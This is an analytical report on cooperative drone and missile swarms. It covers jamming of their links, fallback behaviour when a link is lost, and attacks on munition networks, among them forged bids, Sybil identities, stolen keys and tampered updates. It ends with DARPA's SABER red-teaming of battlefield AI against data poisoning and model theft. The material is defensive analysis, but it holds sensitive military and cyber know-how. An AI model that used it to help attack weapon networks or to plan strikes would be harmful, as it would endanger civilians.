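Newdick also suggests that an AI-controlled swarm can keep "near-perfect combat efficiency" as it loses members. That can be true only if the swarm has drones to spare, because each lost drone is also a lost warhead. If ten single-use drones have ten targets and three drones are lost, the remaining seven cannot hit every target, but they can cooperate to hit the seven most important ones.

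### Several drones, one operator

Auterion, a drone software company, has shown how one person can attack with several drones at once. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an article by the reporter Katrina Manson, describes the demonstration, which took place on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives flew in a V formation towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator marked five points on the tank in the image from the lead drone's camera and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres without help and hit the side of the tank one after another.

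A person chose all five aim points, so the drones did not divide up targets they had found themselves. The points came from one drone's camera, so the other four must have received some of that information, either directly or through the operator's controller, which suggests level 2. After the button press, each drone could have finished the attack by tracking its own part of the tank, with no further messages. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that one operator can release five drones at once than that the drones worked together.

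Auterion has also tested its system with live explosives. Drones using its technology destroyed three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack at a National Guard base in Florida. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition, and the Pentagon released a video of it in January 2026. Auterion has since controlled two groups of 11 drones each. These real flights are stronger evidence than any simulation, but the inflatable tanks could not move, shoot back or jam radios.

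In Ukraine, by contrast, Auterion's drones act individually, according to InternetUA. The company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes there, hundreds of them with software that helps to identify the target. The Ukrainian armed forces would not comment on these figures.

Some evidence of cooperation comes from Ukraine. In September 2025 a Shield AI manager told Janes that the company was testing V-BAT with a Ukrainian attack drone. V-BAT finds a target and sends the data to the attack drone. This is level 2 in one direction, and it is simpler than having every munition merge reports from all the others because the attack drone only has to receive. Shield AI had donated four V-BATs to a Ukrainian unit and expected the pairing to be operational before the end of 2025.

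The strongest claim from the war is that drones running the Swarmer software have reportedly decided among themselves when to attack. Timing an attack is a form of task allocation, though a more limited one than dividing several targets. The claim comes from press reports that draw on the company's own account, and there are no published data on how often the software succeeded or what happened when drones lost contact.

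Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* reports a test in which drones defending against other drones arranged themselves into a wall and responded when the incoming group split. The wall stayed effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. This is encouraging evidence that the group can tolerate a brief fault in a few members, but jamming could cut off every member at once, which is a much harder problem.

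### Britain's missiles

Britain has worked towards cooperative missiles since at least April 2021, when Dstl's £3.5 million Co-operative Strike Weapons Technology Demonstrator began. The two-year project was meant to develop hardware and software for missiles that exchange data and to study how armed forces might use them. New Atlas' *UK Ministry of Defence developing missiles that talk to each another* reported that the technology could be part of a network of missiles within five years, or by about 2026.

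The British missile most likely to use such technology is SPEAR, also called SPEAR 3, a small cruise missile with a range of more than 100 kilometres, made by the European company MBDA. In June 2023 MBDA unveiled Orchestrike, a system of software and data links that would let missiles cooperate in flight, and in 2024 it named SPEAR as the first weapon to receive it. It is unclear how much Orchestrike draws on the Dstl project.

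Orchestrike is designed for level 3. Scott (2024), in *Farnborough 2024*, lists three tactics: reassigning targets, arriving at the same time and flying around air defences. An MBDA spokesperson told Airforce Technology (*Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile*) that the missiles could reassign targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact. At 250 metres per second, a missile would then be 5 kilometres from its target. MBDA says the missiles will act only within limits that an operator sets (Aviation & Defence Universe, *Orchestrike MBDA accelerates deployment of AI for SPEAR cruise missiles*, 2024).

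The evidence that MBDA's concept works comes from simulation. Scott reports that MBDA spent the year before July 2024 developing it through modelling and experiments at its site north of London. FlightGlobal (2024) describes a simulator that included real missile AI and hardware, including the new data links. But the simulator did not expose the links to the heat, vibration and distances of a real flight. Golden Horde had tested target reassignment and simultaneous arrival with real bombs three years earlier.

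MBDA is starting low-rate production of SPEAR in 2026, but it is unclear whether these missiles include the missile-to-missile link. Barton (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, describes a two-way data link that can update the missile's course, give it a new target or cancel its mission, all of which require only a link to the launch aircraft. The first production missiles therefore probably do not cooperate, and Orchestrike would come later as an upgrade. MBDA could also have installed suitable radios from the start and left the cooperation software for later.

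SPEAR is not yet in service, with or without Orchestrike. Jennings (2026), in *SPEAR 3 flies on F-35B for first time*, reports that Britain plans to field the missile on its F-35B fighters in the early 2030s. Defence Equipment & Support, the UK's military procurement agency, says that the missile's first guided firing demonstrated release from an aircraft and controlled flight over a long distance, without a live warhead. Because that trial involved only one missile, it could not test a link between missiles.

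### What outsiders can tell

The Aviationist (2026) reports that people in Iraq recovered a LUCAS drone with no apparent damage to its airframe. Investigators who examine an intact drone can identify its antennas, radios, cameras and processors. They can rule out radio cooperation if it has no radio, but the presence of a radio shows only that the drone could have exchanged messages, not whether it did or what the messages were for.

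The software is harder to judge. A drone with a camera and a powerful processor might run a program that coordinates a group, or one that guides a single drone during its final dive. The owner can also change the software without changing how the drone looks, so photographs on the internet cannot show whether a particular LUCAS cooperates with others. Investigators might be able to extract the program from a captured drone, unless the designers encrypted it or made it erase itself.

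Radio monitoring can provide further evidence, since a listener may be able to tell which drones transmit and when, even if the messages are encrypted. But the amount of traffic does not prove whether the drones are dividing tasks. A mesh network that relays video to pilots also carries a lot of data, and silent drones may be following a plan they agreed on earlier or reacting to each other's movements.

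Behaviour after a loss is better evidence of cooperation. If one drone is lost and another turns towards the lost drone's target, the second may have taken over the task, or it may have been following a preset route that included the turn. Observers could rule out a preset plan only after seeing the same response in many attacks, with losses at different moments. Outsiders rarely have such records, so they can easily mistake good planning for cooperation.

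Governments and manufacturers know what their software does, but they have reasons to exaggerate its abilities or keep them secret. Companies publicise successful tests to attract customers, which is why American and European products dominate the public evidence. This evidence does not show how far Chinese or Israeli munitions cooperate.

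## What happens when the link is jammed?

A group of munitions can divide tasks by radio only while its messages get through. A jammer drowns out those messages, and encrypting them doesn't make them any easier to receive.

### Why short links are harder to jam

A message gets through if its signal is strong enough at the receiver compared with everything else arriving there. Radio signals weaken as they spread out, so in open air, doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter, and ten times the distance cuts it to a hundredth.

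Suppose a munition is 100 kilometres from its operator, 10 kilometres from a jammer and 1 kilometre from a neighbouring munition, and all three transmitters are equally powerful. The jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the operator's, so the munition receives no commands. But the neighbour's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the jammer's. To drown out the neighbour as thoroughly as the operator, the jammer would have to be 10,000 times more powerful.

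In practice the advantage is smaller, because a munition's radio is small and a jammer on the ground can be large. The advantage also shrinks during the attack if the jammers are near the target. When the munition is half a kilometre from the jammer and still a kilometre from its neighbour, the interference is four times stronger than the neighbour's signal.

Jamming affects receivers, so it can cut a link in one direction only. A jammer near the target may block a drone there from receiving commands, while a distant relay or ground station still receives the drone's video. The operator may then still see video from a drone that no longer responds.

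A relay replaces one long link with several short ones, but every link has to work. If each of five links works 90 per cent of the time, the chain works only 59 per cent. A mesh provides alternative routes. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, quotes Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND, who compares a relay to people passing buckets of water along a line to a fire, and a mesh to three or four such lines that can also pass buckets between them. With two independent links at each stage, the five-stage chain would work 95 per cent of the time. Real links are less independent, because a jammer that disrupts one often disrupts the one beside it.

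Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reports that Russia's mesh-linked drones maintain control even when defences shoot down 80 per cent of them. That can be true only if the surviving drones are close enough together to form an unbroken path. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says that a defender has to jam every drone in the network. That is necessary to silence the whole network, but a defender protecting a city only needs to cut off the drones that are about to strike.

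Jamming also has drawbacks for the defender. A jammer reveals its position by transmitting, and some weapons can home in on it. The jammer can also disrupt friendly radios. A Wall Street Journal opinion piece, summarised by Vlasti.net, points out that Ukrainian forces rely on many of the signals they are trying to jam, so they have to choose carefully when to jam.

### Jamming satellite navigation

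News reports often call a drone "jammed" without saying whether it lost its data link or its satellite navigation. For satellite navigation, such as GPS, a munition works out its position from separate one-way signals. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals arrive very faint and a nearby jammer can easily drown them out.

A drone that loses only its link can still fly to the coordinates its crew loaded before launch, but nobody can redirect it or call it off. If it loses only satellite navigation, its operator can still send commands and steer by the roads and rivers in the video. If it loses both, it has to rely on its own sensors.

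When one munition in a cooperative group loses satellite navigation, the loss can also affect members that still have it. A munition with an error in its own position estimate will report wrong positions for the targets it detects, and a working link will spread those errors to the others.

A munition can estimate its position without satellites by measuring its own acceleration, though the error grows with time. It can also compare the ground below with stored pictures. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has begun doing this to rely less on satellite signals. This can help a drone navigate, but it does not restore contact with the operator.

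### Defences and their costs

A group can protect its link by spreading the signal over a much wider range of frequencies than the message needs, or by jumping between frequencies in a pattern that only its members know. The jammer then has to spread its interference thinly over the whole range or guess where the signal will go next. But the group uses more of the radio spectrum to send the same message, and its members need closely matched clocks to follow the pattern together.

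A directional antenna receives well from one direction and poorly from others, so interference from the side does less harm. It helps little if the jammer and the neighbour are in the same direction. It also has to keep pointing at the neighbour while both are moving, and it may miss a warning from elsewhere. Radios with several antennas can achieve a similar effect electronically. According to the British consultancy Calibre Defence, Russian drones carry mesh radios with several antennas, which make the link more reliable (shortened translation in Texty.org.ua, 2026).

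Rerouting sends a message around a blocked link through other members. Each relay has to receive the message and transmit it again, so if all the relays share one channel and take turns, a three-hop message uses three times as much radio time as a direct one.

The group can also send less data. A target's position fits into a very short message, which the sender can repeat until it gets through, whereas live video needs a continuous stream. Munitions that share out tasks may therefore be able to cooperate over a link that is too poor for a human pilot. However, their information about each other gets older, and a neighbour's silence may mean either that it has nothing to report or that it no longer exists.

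Each defence also changes how easily an enemy can detect the group, since any transmission may reveal that munitions are coming.

| Defence | Data rate | Delay | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the signal | Lower | Some, while members match their clocks | Lower, because the signal is closer to background noise |
| Directional antennas | Same or higher | Some, while antennas find their neighbours | Lower, except in the direction of the beam |
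| Rerouting | Lower | Grows with every hop | Higher, because more radios transmit |
| Sending less | Lower | News may wait for the next message | Lower |

One defence can also make another less effective. Rerouting is easiest when every member can hear all its neighbours, but a directional antenna may prevent this.

### Russia's mesh-linked drones over Kyiv

A contest between mesh networks and jamming over Kyiv in 2026 involved Russia's Geran drones, which are versions of the Shahed-136. Ukrainian officials use both names.

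Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month, according to Euromaidan Press, and its forces used to control some of them through smuggled or stolen Starlink terminals. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked the Starlink terminals that Russia was using without authorisation, and Russia turned to mesh radios instead. It had already built relay chains by the autumn of 2025, so losing Starlink sped up a change already under way.

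The new link was more expensive and had a shorter range. According to Texty.org.ua, the cheaper Starlink terminals suitable for drones cost a little over $400, while the Chinese mesh radios cost between $2,000 and $12,000. Most military mesh systems become much less effective between 100 and 200 kilometres, whereas Starlink works over much of the planet.

Moroziuk explains that the chain starts at ground relay stations near the front line or along Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus, and that drones then pass the signal from one to the next. In April, UNITED24 Media reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, was seeing mesh-linked drones fly deeper and deeper behind Ukrainian lines.

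By September the control range had reached 150 to 175 kilometres, about twice the 2025 figure, according to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026). This estimate comes from Ukrainian sources and a Kyiv research centre that studies captured equipment. The range is measured from the ground station, so the operator can be much further away. Kyiv is roughly 100 kilometres from the nearest part of Belarus, well within that range. Video quality and delay are the main limits on extending it. Delay matters little to Russia because it mostly uses these drones against stationary targets, such as railway and fuel sites.

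In late September (September 27, according to 24 Kanal), a Geran-5 struck the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. The Ukrainian outlet Focus calls this jet-powered model closer to a small cruise missile than to a drone. Russian forces released video of the attack, raising the question of how a drone could transmit live pictures from a city full of jammers. Moroziuk reports that, according to Beskrestnov, a second jet-powered drone circled nearly 3 kilometres above the site, filming the strike and relaying the signal for the Geran-5. At that height it would have had a clear view over the buildings. 24 Kanal reports that the second drone later left Kyiv and destroyed a McDonald's warehouse.

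A human steered the Geran-5. Beskrestnov said the operation required precise calculations and cooperation between the pilots, and he was sure they had sat next to each other. If he is right, the coordination took place between people. Nothing in his account suggests that either drone chose a target or changed its task because of a message from the other. The strike is therefore evidence that a relay (level 1 cooperation) can survive in a heavily jammed city, but not that Russian drones can cooperate by themselves.

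When a drone hit a building belonging to Ukraine's security service, Beskrestnov found that no other Shahed had been flying nearby to relay the signal. NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026) reports his suggestion that Russia had instead hidden one to three repeaters in Kyiv. He stressed that this hypothesis might be wrong. Specialists who examined wreckage had found no other communications equipment that would explain the remote control.

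Calibre Defence had concluded that Ukraine could not reliably jam the mesh links, but Ukraine was already working on a way to do it. On November 2 Beskrestnov announced that a network of jammers aimed at the mesh radios was complete. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, describes it as a large-scale system against remotely controlled Shaheds. InternetUA reports that it took a few weeks to build and has equipment at hundreds of sites, and Saillofest (2026), in *Drones russes*, also puts the number of sites in the hundreds. Using many sites puts a jammer close to a drone almost anywhere over the city, which removes much of the advantage of a short link.

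Beskrestnov says the jammers forced Russia to pause and modify its drones. He is the main source for the Russian method and the Ukrainian response, and as a government adviser he has reason to present the response as a success.

On December 2 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people, injuring 47 and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that one set of jammers now blocked satellite navigation over the capital and another blocked radio control, so the drones were using autonomous guidance and striking almost at random.

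If that account is right, the jamming worked as intended and people still died. As Beskrestnov pointed out, jammers can't bring a Shahed down or direct it to a particular area, so the defences still have to shoot it down. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes both parts of the defence at a site near the Belarusian border, where an electronic warfare antenna turned to another part of the sky and the air force intercepted a drone soon afterwards. It is unclear whether the jamming reduced casualties, because nobody knows what the operators would have hit if they had kept control.

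### What a munition does without its link

A munition that loses contact cannot wait indefinitely for instructions, because a glide bomb keeps losing height and even a loitering munition eventually runs out of fuel or battery power. Designers can choose from four basic fallback behaviours.

A munition that loses its link can continue with its last plan. If a person picked the target before the link failed, the munition is still carrying out a human decision. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection. This is dangerous if the situation changes, such as when an ambulance pulls up beside the target, because the munition can no longer receive an order to abort.

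A munition whose link is jammed can search for a target itself. This helps if the original target has moved, but it lets software choose the target when nobody can correct a mistake. US policy restricts this for semi-autonomous weapons. Beskrestnov says that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm on December 2.

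A munition whose link is jammed can go to a safe point, the fallback that Golden Horde's bombs used in their first test. This wastes the munition but limits the harm. The planners need to find a place that stays within reach throughout the flight and where an explosion would hurt nobody. The munition also has to determine its own position, so an enemy who jams satellite navigation as well may prevent it from getting there.

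Finally, the munition can abort at once, for example by disarming its warhead and coming down. This requires no navigation, but the munition falls wherever it is, and even a disarmed one can kill people if it falls on a city.

An enemy who knows what a munition does when it loses its link can exploit that behaviour. If the munition always aborts, a jammer is a complete defence against it. If it attacks whatever it can find, jamming may save the intended target but cause the munition to hit a nearby building instead.

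Designers can combine these choices. A munition might wait briefly for the link to return, then continue if a person has already approved its target, and otherwise go to a safe point. Too short a wait wastes munitions on brief interruptions, but a glide bomb that waits too long may no longer have enough height to reach the safe point.

### When the network splits

Jamming can also divide a group into parts that still work but cannot communicate with each other. Suppose four survey drones, A, B, C and D, have to map four flooded areas. They are assigned tasks 1 to 4 respectively, with task 1 the most important and task 4 the least. If the group loses members, the survivors do the most important tasks first.

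Jamming now cuts D off, while A, B and C can still exchange messages. D receives nothing, treats the other three as lost and switches to task 1. A, B and C treat D as lost and continue with tasks 1, 2 and 3. A and D both do task 1, and no drone does task 4, even though every drone followed the rule. If the jamming had separated A and B from C and D instead, C and D would have switched to tasks 1 and 2, which A and B were already doing, and no drone would have done tasks 3 and 4.

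D would have done better to keep its original task, but only because the others were still flying.

| What D does when it loses contact | If A, B and C are still flying | If A, B and C are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its task | All four tasks done | Only task 4 done |
| Switches to the most important task | Task 1 done twice, task 4 not done | Only task 1 done |

D cannot determine from silence alone which column applies, even with better allocation software. If its receiver picks up strong interference, jamming is a likely explanation, although the defences may also have shot down the others.

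Designers of distributed databases have a similar problem when a network splits, and one common solution is to let only a majority make changes. Under that rule D would keep task 4, because one drone out of four is not a majority. The rule suits munitions less well because the group shrinks as its members strike their targets. Once two of the four are gone, the other two are not a majority of the original group, so they couldn't change the plan even with a perfect link between them.

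If contact returns, an auction like the one Choi and colleagues designed can remove the duplication, but with munitions this has to happen before the first one hits.

### Does jamming lead to more autonomy?

Jamming arguably pushes militaries toward autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled weapon is much less useful once the enemy cuts its link, while a weapon that makes its own decisions can carry on. When jamming is heavy, the side that relies less on human control therefore gains an advantage, and the other side comes under pressure to do the same.

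The war in Ukraine provides some support for this. Just Security describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Beskrestnov says the drones in the December attack on Kyiv relied on autonomous guidance because jamming had blocked the alternatives.

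A jammed drone can navigate autonomously without selecting its own target. With stored images of the ground, it can reach a building that a person has chosen, even if it receives no radio signals. Software that follows an already selected tank through the last few hundred metres also reduces the effect of jamming. The case for autonomous target selection under jamming is strongest for targets that move unpredictably or that nobody has found before launch.

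Armed forces can also respond to jamming with a better link. When Russia lost Starlink, it paid at least five times as much for mesh radios that kept its operators in control. It has also turned to fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. Russia was developing the V2U's autonomy during the same period, so a military can pursue both responses. But the spending on better links suggests that keeping a human pilot is worth a lot of money to a military.

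A military may also accept some failed attacks rather than let software choose the targets. Armed forces already use some weapons, such as the Altius drone, with less autonomy than the technology allows. Just Security interprets US policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has not directly said it deploys none.

This restraint may not last. Just Security notes that such policies often reflect technical problems, including hacking and attacks on unintended targets, so better software would weaken some of the reasons for them. Restraint also depends on the user. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone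 had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

How long a military holds back will probably depend on how much it loses when an attack fails. A force with plenty of munitions can abort and try again the next day. Holding back is much harder for a force that is short of munitions and constantly jammed, especially if its weapons already contain software that can select targets. It might only need to change the fallback setting, and an outside observer would be unlikely to notice.

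## How could an attacker get false messages into the network?

A false message may leave no sign of an attack, whereas jamming is noticeable because the munitions stop receiving each other's messages and switch to their fallback behaviour. With a false message, the link still seems to work, and the munitions carry on with a plan that an enemy has influenced.

Few munitions in service exchange messages with each other, so there is hardly any combat evidence about false messages. The possible attacks are clear from how secure networks operate, and audits of other weapons give some idea of how well armed forces apply the known defences.

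### What the attacker has

An attacker with only a radio can record the group's messages and transmit new ones. An attacker who recovers a munition that crashed or failed to explode may be able to extract its software and its keys, the secret numbers its cryptography depends on. An attacker with access to the supply chain or the software update process can change munitions before launch.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists similar categories that the Pentagon uses when it tests weapons. A remote user has neither permission to use a system nor physical access to it. A near-sider has physical access but no permission, like a visitor touring a warship. An insider has both. Someone who picks up a crashed munition is a near-sider, while a dishonest employee at the factory is an insider.

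In one test that GAO reviewed, the weapon kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders, who can physically reach a system but aren't authorised to use it. This would be a serious weakness in a munition. Guards can keep strangers away from a ship, but munitions fly towards the enemy and some land intact, like the LUCAS drone recovered in Iraq.

### What each safeguard prevents

Authentication is the main defence against an attacker with only a radio. In the simplest version, the members of the network share a key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. This suits a link that carries little data, because a 32-bit code adds only four bytes. An attacker who guesses the code has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

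The code does not show when the sender wrote the message. Suppose the survey vehicles from the earlier example use the same keys on Monday and Tuesday, and on Monday C announces that it has finished task 2. An attacker records the announcement and transmits it again on Tuesday. The code is still correct, so the group skips task 2.

A time stamp prevents an attacker from replaying old messages, provided the authentication code also covers the stamp, so that nobody can change it undetected. The designers have to decide how old a message may be. A strict limit can reject genuine messages delayed by passing through several relays, but a generous one gives an attacker time to repeat them. The members' clocks also have to agree, which is harder if they take the time from satellite navigation and an enemy interferes with it. Numbering the messages and rejecting any number that has already arrived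 avoids the need for clocks, but a member that restarts in flight has to find out which number the others have reached.

Encryption alone does not guarantee that a message is genuine. Some forms of encryption let an attacker alter a message without being able to read it, and an attacker can also resend an encrypted message without knowing exactly what it says. Modern systems therefore usually combine encryption with authentication.

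| Attack | Encryption | Authentication | Time stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads a message | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| An outsider invents or alters a message | Unreliable | Prevents it | No help |
| An outsider repeats an old message | No help | No help alone | Prevent it, if authenticated |
| A member with a valid key sends false data | No help | No help | No help |

All three safeguards fail in the last row because none checks whether the message is true. A deliberately false message from a munition that an enemy controls passes the same checks as an uncompromised munition's mistaken report about a decoy.

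### A forged bid for task 1

In the survey example, the auction gave task 1 to A, task 2 to C and task 3 to B, for a total of 19. Now an attacker invents a fourth vehicle, D, which bids 20 for task 1.

A's bid of 9 for task 1 loses to D's, so A bids 7 for task 2 and beats C's 6. B wins task 3 with a bid of 4. C gets no task because its scores of 5, 6 and 1 are all lower than the winning bids. D never acts, so task 1 is left undone and the total score falls from 19 to 11, although C could have done task 1 for a score of 5.

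None of the real vehicles has made a mistake, and the plan contains no conflicts. The sum of the winning bids has risen from 19 to 31, so anyone who judged the plan by that total would think it had improved.

The software could reject any bid above 10, because no real vehicle scores that high, but a false bid of 9.5 does the same harm as one of 20. A better defence is to make the winner report progress and to reopen the task if it doesn't. This takes time, which a gliding munition may not have, and an attacker who can forge a bid can probably forge a progress report.

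Authentication blocks the false bid at the start if D has no valid key. If the attacker has taken a valid key from a captured vehicle, the bid goes through and can be very damaging.

### Invented members

Each vehicle in this auction can win only one task, so D can block only one. To block all three and reduce the total to zero, the attacker needs three invented vehicles, each of which outbids the real ones. A single radio can send the messages for all three.

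Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. It is especially useful against groups that vote. If four drones decide by majority and an attacker adds five invented ones, the invented drones have five of the nine votes and can outvote the real drones even when all four agree.

Sybil attacks are hard to prevent on the internet, where strangers can join a network freely. But a military knows which munitions it is launching, so a crew can load each one with a list of permitted members before take-off. The munitions can then ignore any name not on the list.

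The list makes the group less flexible. In Golden Horde's third test, bombs from two aircraft joined one network with a ground station, so a list would have had to cover all of them. If commanders want munitions from a later wave or an allied force to be able to join, the list has to include them in advance. An attacker could try to use the name of any listed munition that is not in the air.

A list also gives little protection if all the munitions share one key. An attacker who extracts that key can send messages under any name on the list, including the name of a munition that the defences have already shot down.

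### One key or many

A single shared key is simple because each message needs only one short code, which every member can check. But one recovered munition exposes the whole group, and possibly every other group that uses the same key.

If each pair of munitions has its own key, an attacker who captures one munition can send messages only in that munition's name. Six munitions would need 15 keys, and a message to the whole group would have to carry five codes, one for each receiver.

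With digital signatures, each munition has a private key for signing, and the others hold a matching public key that can check a signature but not create one. One signature is enough for all the receivers. However, a common type takes up 64 bytes, which may be more than the target report it protects, and signatures take more computing to create and check than the short codes do.

Separate keys also let the group expel one member. With a single shared key, the group can exclude a captured munition only by giving every other member a new key, which is hard to do safely when the captured munition can read the group's messages.

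### Withdrawing a key in flight

A munition in flight may have no way to check whether a key is still valid, whereas a web browser can check a website's key online. Someone has to discover that an enemy has a key, and a message withdrawing it has to reach every member of the network, possibly through jamming.

If the notice reaches only some of them, their membership lists will differ. Suppose D used a stolen key, and B and C receive the notice but A does not. A still treats task 1 as D's, so it takes task 2. B takes task 1 and C is left with task 3. The total is 16, which is better than 11 but short of 19.

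The power to withdraw keys is also dangerous. An attacker who can forge a withdrawal notice can expel genuine members. If only the launch crew can issue notices, the group depends on a long link that is easy to jam. If members can expel each other by vote, a Sybil attack could let the attacker outvote the genuine members.

Letting the keys expire is often easier. A crew can load keys that work for one mission only, so they are useless by the time a laboratory has extracted them from the wreckage. This works well for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but less well for loitering munitions that stay up for hours, or for a force that uses one set of keys for a week because changing them is a nuisance. If the keys expire too early, a delayed launch could also leave the munitions rejecting each other's messages.

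Designers can add chips that erase the keys when someone opens them. But a recovered munition may still contain the software, which nobody can withdraw. An enemy might use it to learn the group's plays, its fallback behaviour and how it scores targets. If the software includes a learned policy, the enemy can also look for inputs that make the policy fail.

### Attacks through suppliers and updates

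An attacker who changes the software before launch does not need to steal a key, because the altered munition has its own. The change can also reach every munition that receives the same update. It might do nothing until a particular situation arises, which makes it hard to find by testing.

The usual defence is for the manufacturer to sign each update, so that the munition installs only software with a valid signature. This stops someone who tampers with the file on its way to the depot, but not someone inside the company who alters the software before it is signed. To guard against insiders, the manufacturer can require several people to approve each change and have a separate team rebuild the program from its source code to check that the two versions match.

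The software-loading mistake in Golden Horde's first flight test was accidental, but a process that lets such a mistake through may also let through deliberate tampering.

GAO noted that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. It also said that counterfeit parts pose a cyber-security risk, but that the tests it reviewed had not covered them.

### Old cryptography in stored weapons

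Armed forces can keep munitions in storage for decades. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. If designers choose the cryptography at the start of a programme and the munition then spends 20 years in a depot, the cryptography has to remain secure for more than 30 years.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. This is less of a problem for munitions than for banks and governments, because a target's position is of little use once the munition has struck, although old recordings could still reveal how a group communicates. Authentication matters more than keeping old messages secret, because it has to work on the day of the launch, however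 old the munition is.

Replacing the cryptography may only require loading new software, or it may require opening thousands of weapons to change a chip. During the changeover, old and new munitions may be unable to communicate. The new ones could accept the old method as well, but an attacker who can break it could then send them false messages too. An attacker could also get into the network through the connection used for updates.

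Post-quantum signatures can also be too large for a small radio. They are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break the signatures in common use today. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, is 2,420 bytes, almost 40 times the size of the 64-byte type. Short codes made with a shared key are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, but they bring back the problem that one captured munition can compromise the group.

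In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement is a reason to ask whether armed forces can update their stored munitions, but it is not evidence of a flaw in any of them, because the companies named no algorithm or weapon.

The NSA wants operators of national security systems to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A munition must be designed with this ability from the start.

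### What audits of real weapons found

The best public evidence on how well weapons resist cyber-attack comes from the United States. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber-security flaws that could endanger their missions.

Many of the flaws were basic. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems still had the default passwords of their commercial software, which the testers looked up on the internet. In one case, the programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

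Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. When one team repeatedly restarted a system, the system's operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information than a real enemy would have. The NSA and the test organisations replied that a real enemy has more time and money. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The reply is stronger for munitions, since an enemy who recovers one can study it for years.

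These results do not give a failure rate for links between munitions. GAO did not identify the weapons, which it chose from programmes ranging from aircraft to ships, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. An attacker guessing a password also needs something to log in to, which for a group of munitions is more likely to be the computer that loads the plan and the keys before launch than the radio link in flight.

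GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found some progress, including more testing during development. But it examined contracts for five programmes, and three had no cyber-security requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. The Pentagon's own guidance warned, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". The five programmes were a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon later added requirements to the three contracts that lacked them.

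In its latest audit, from July 2026, GAO found that fewer major programmes had completed cyber-security assessments before key stages of development than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster route meant to take five years, only four of 19 had completed the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. The project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber plans two key cyber-security tests after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

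Most programmes also lack a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device, including those already inside its network. Zero trust would limit what an attacker with a stolen key could do inside a network of cooperative munitions, but it would not show whether a target report was true.

The 2026 figures count assessments, so they cannot show whether weapons have become easier or harder to attack since 2018. GAO says staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how closely the Pentagon's independent test office can oversee weapon programmes, so outsiders may learn less in future.

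### SABER

Ordinary cyber-security tests check for ways into a system, but they may miss attacks on the AI inside it, such as altering an object so that an image-recognition program misidentifies it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started a programme called SABER in 2025 to test for both kinds of weakness.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full access to the data and the program, and that it was unclear how well such attacks would work in the field. DARPA's SABER project aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, was particularly interested in how an enemy might combine several kinds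 of attack.

*How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (Military and Aerospace Electronics, 2025) lists data poisoning and model stealing among the threats behind the programme. Data poisoning is tampering with the examples used to train a system, which an attacker could do through the supply chain. One way to steal a model would be to take it from a recovered munition.

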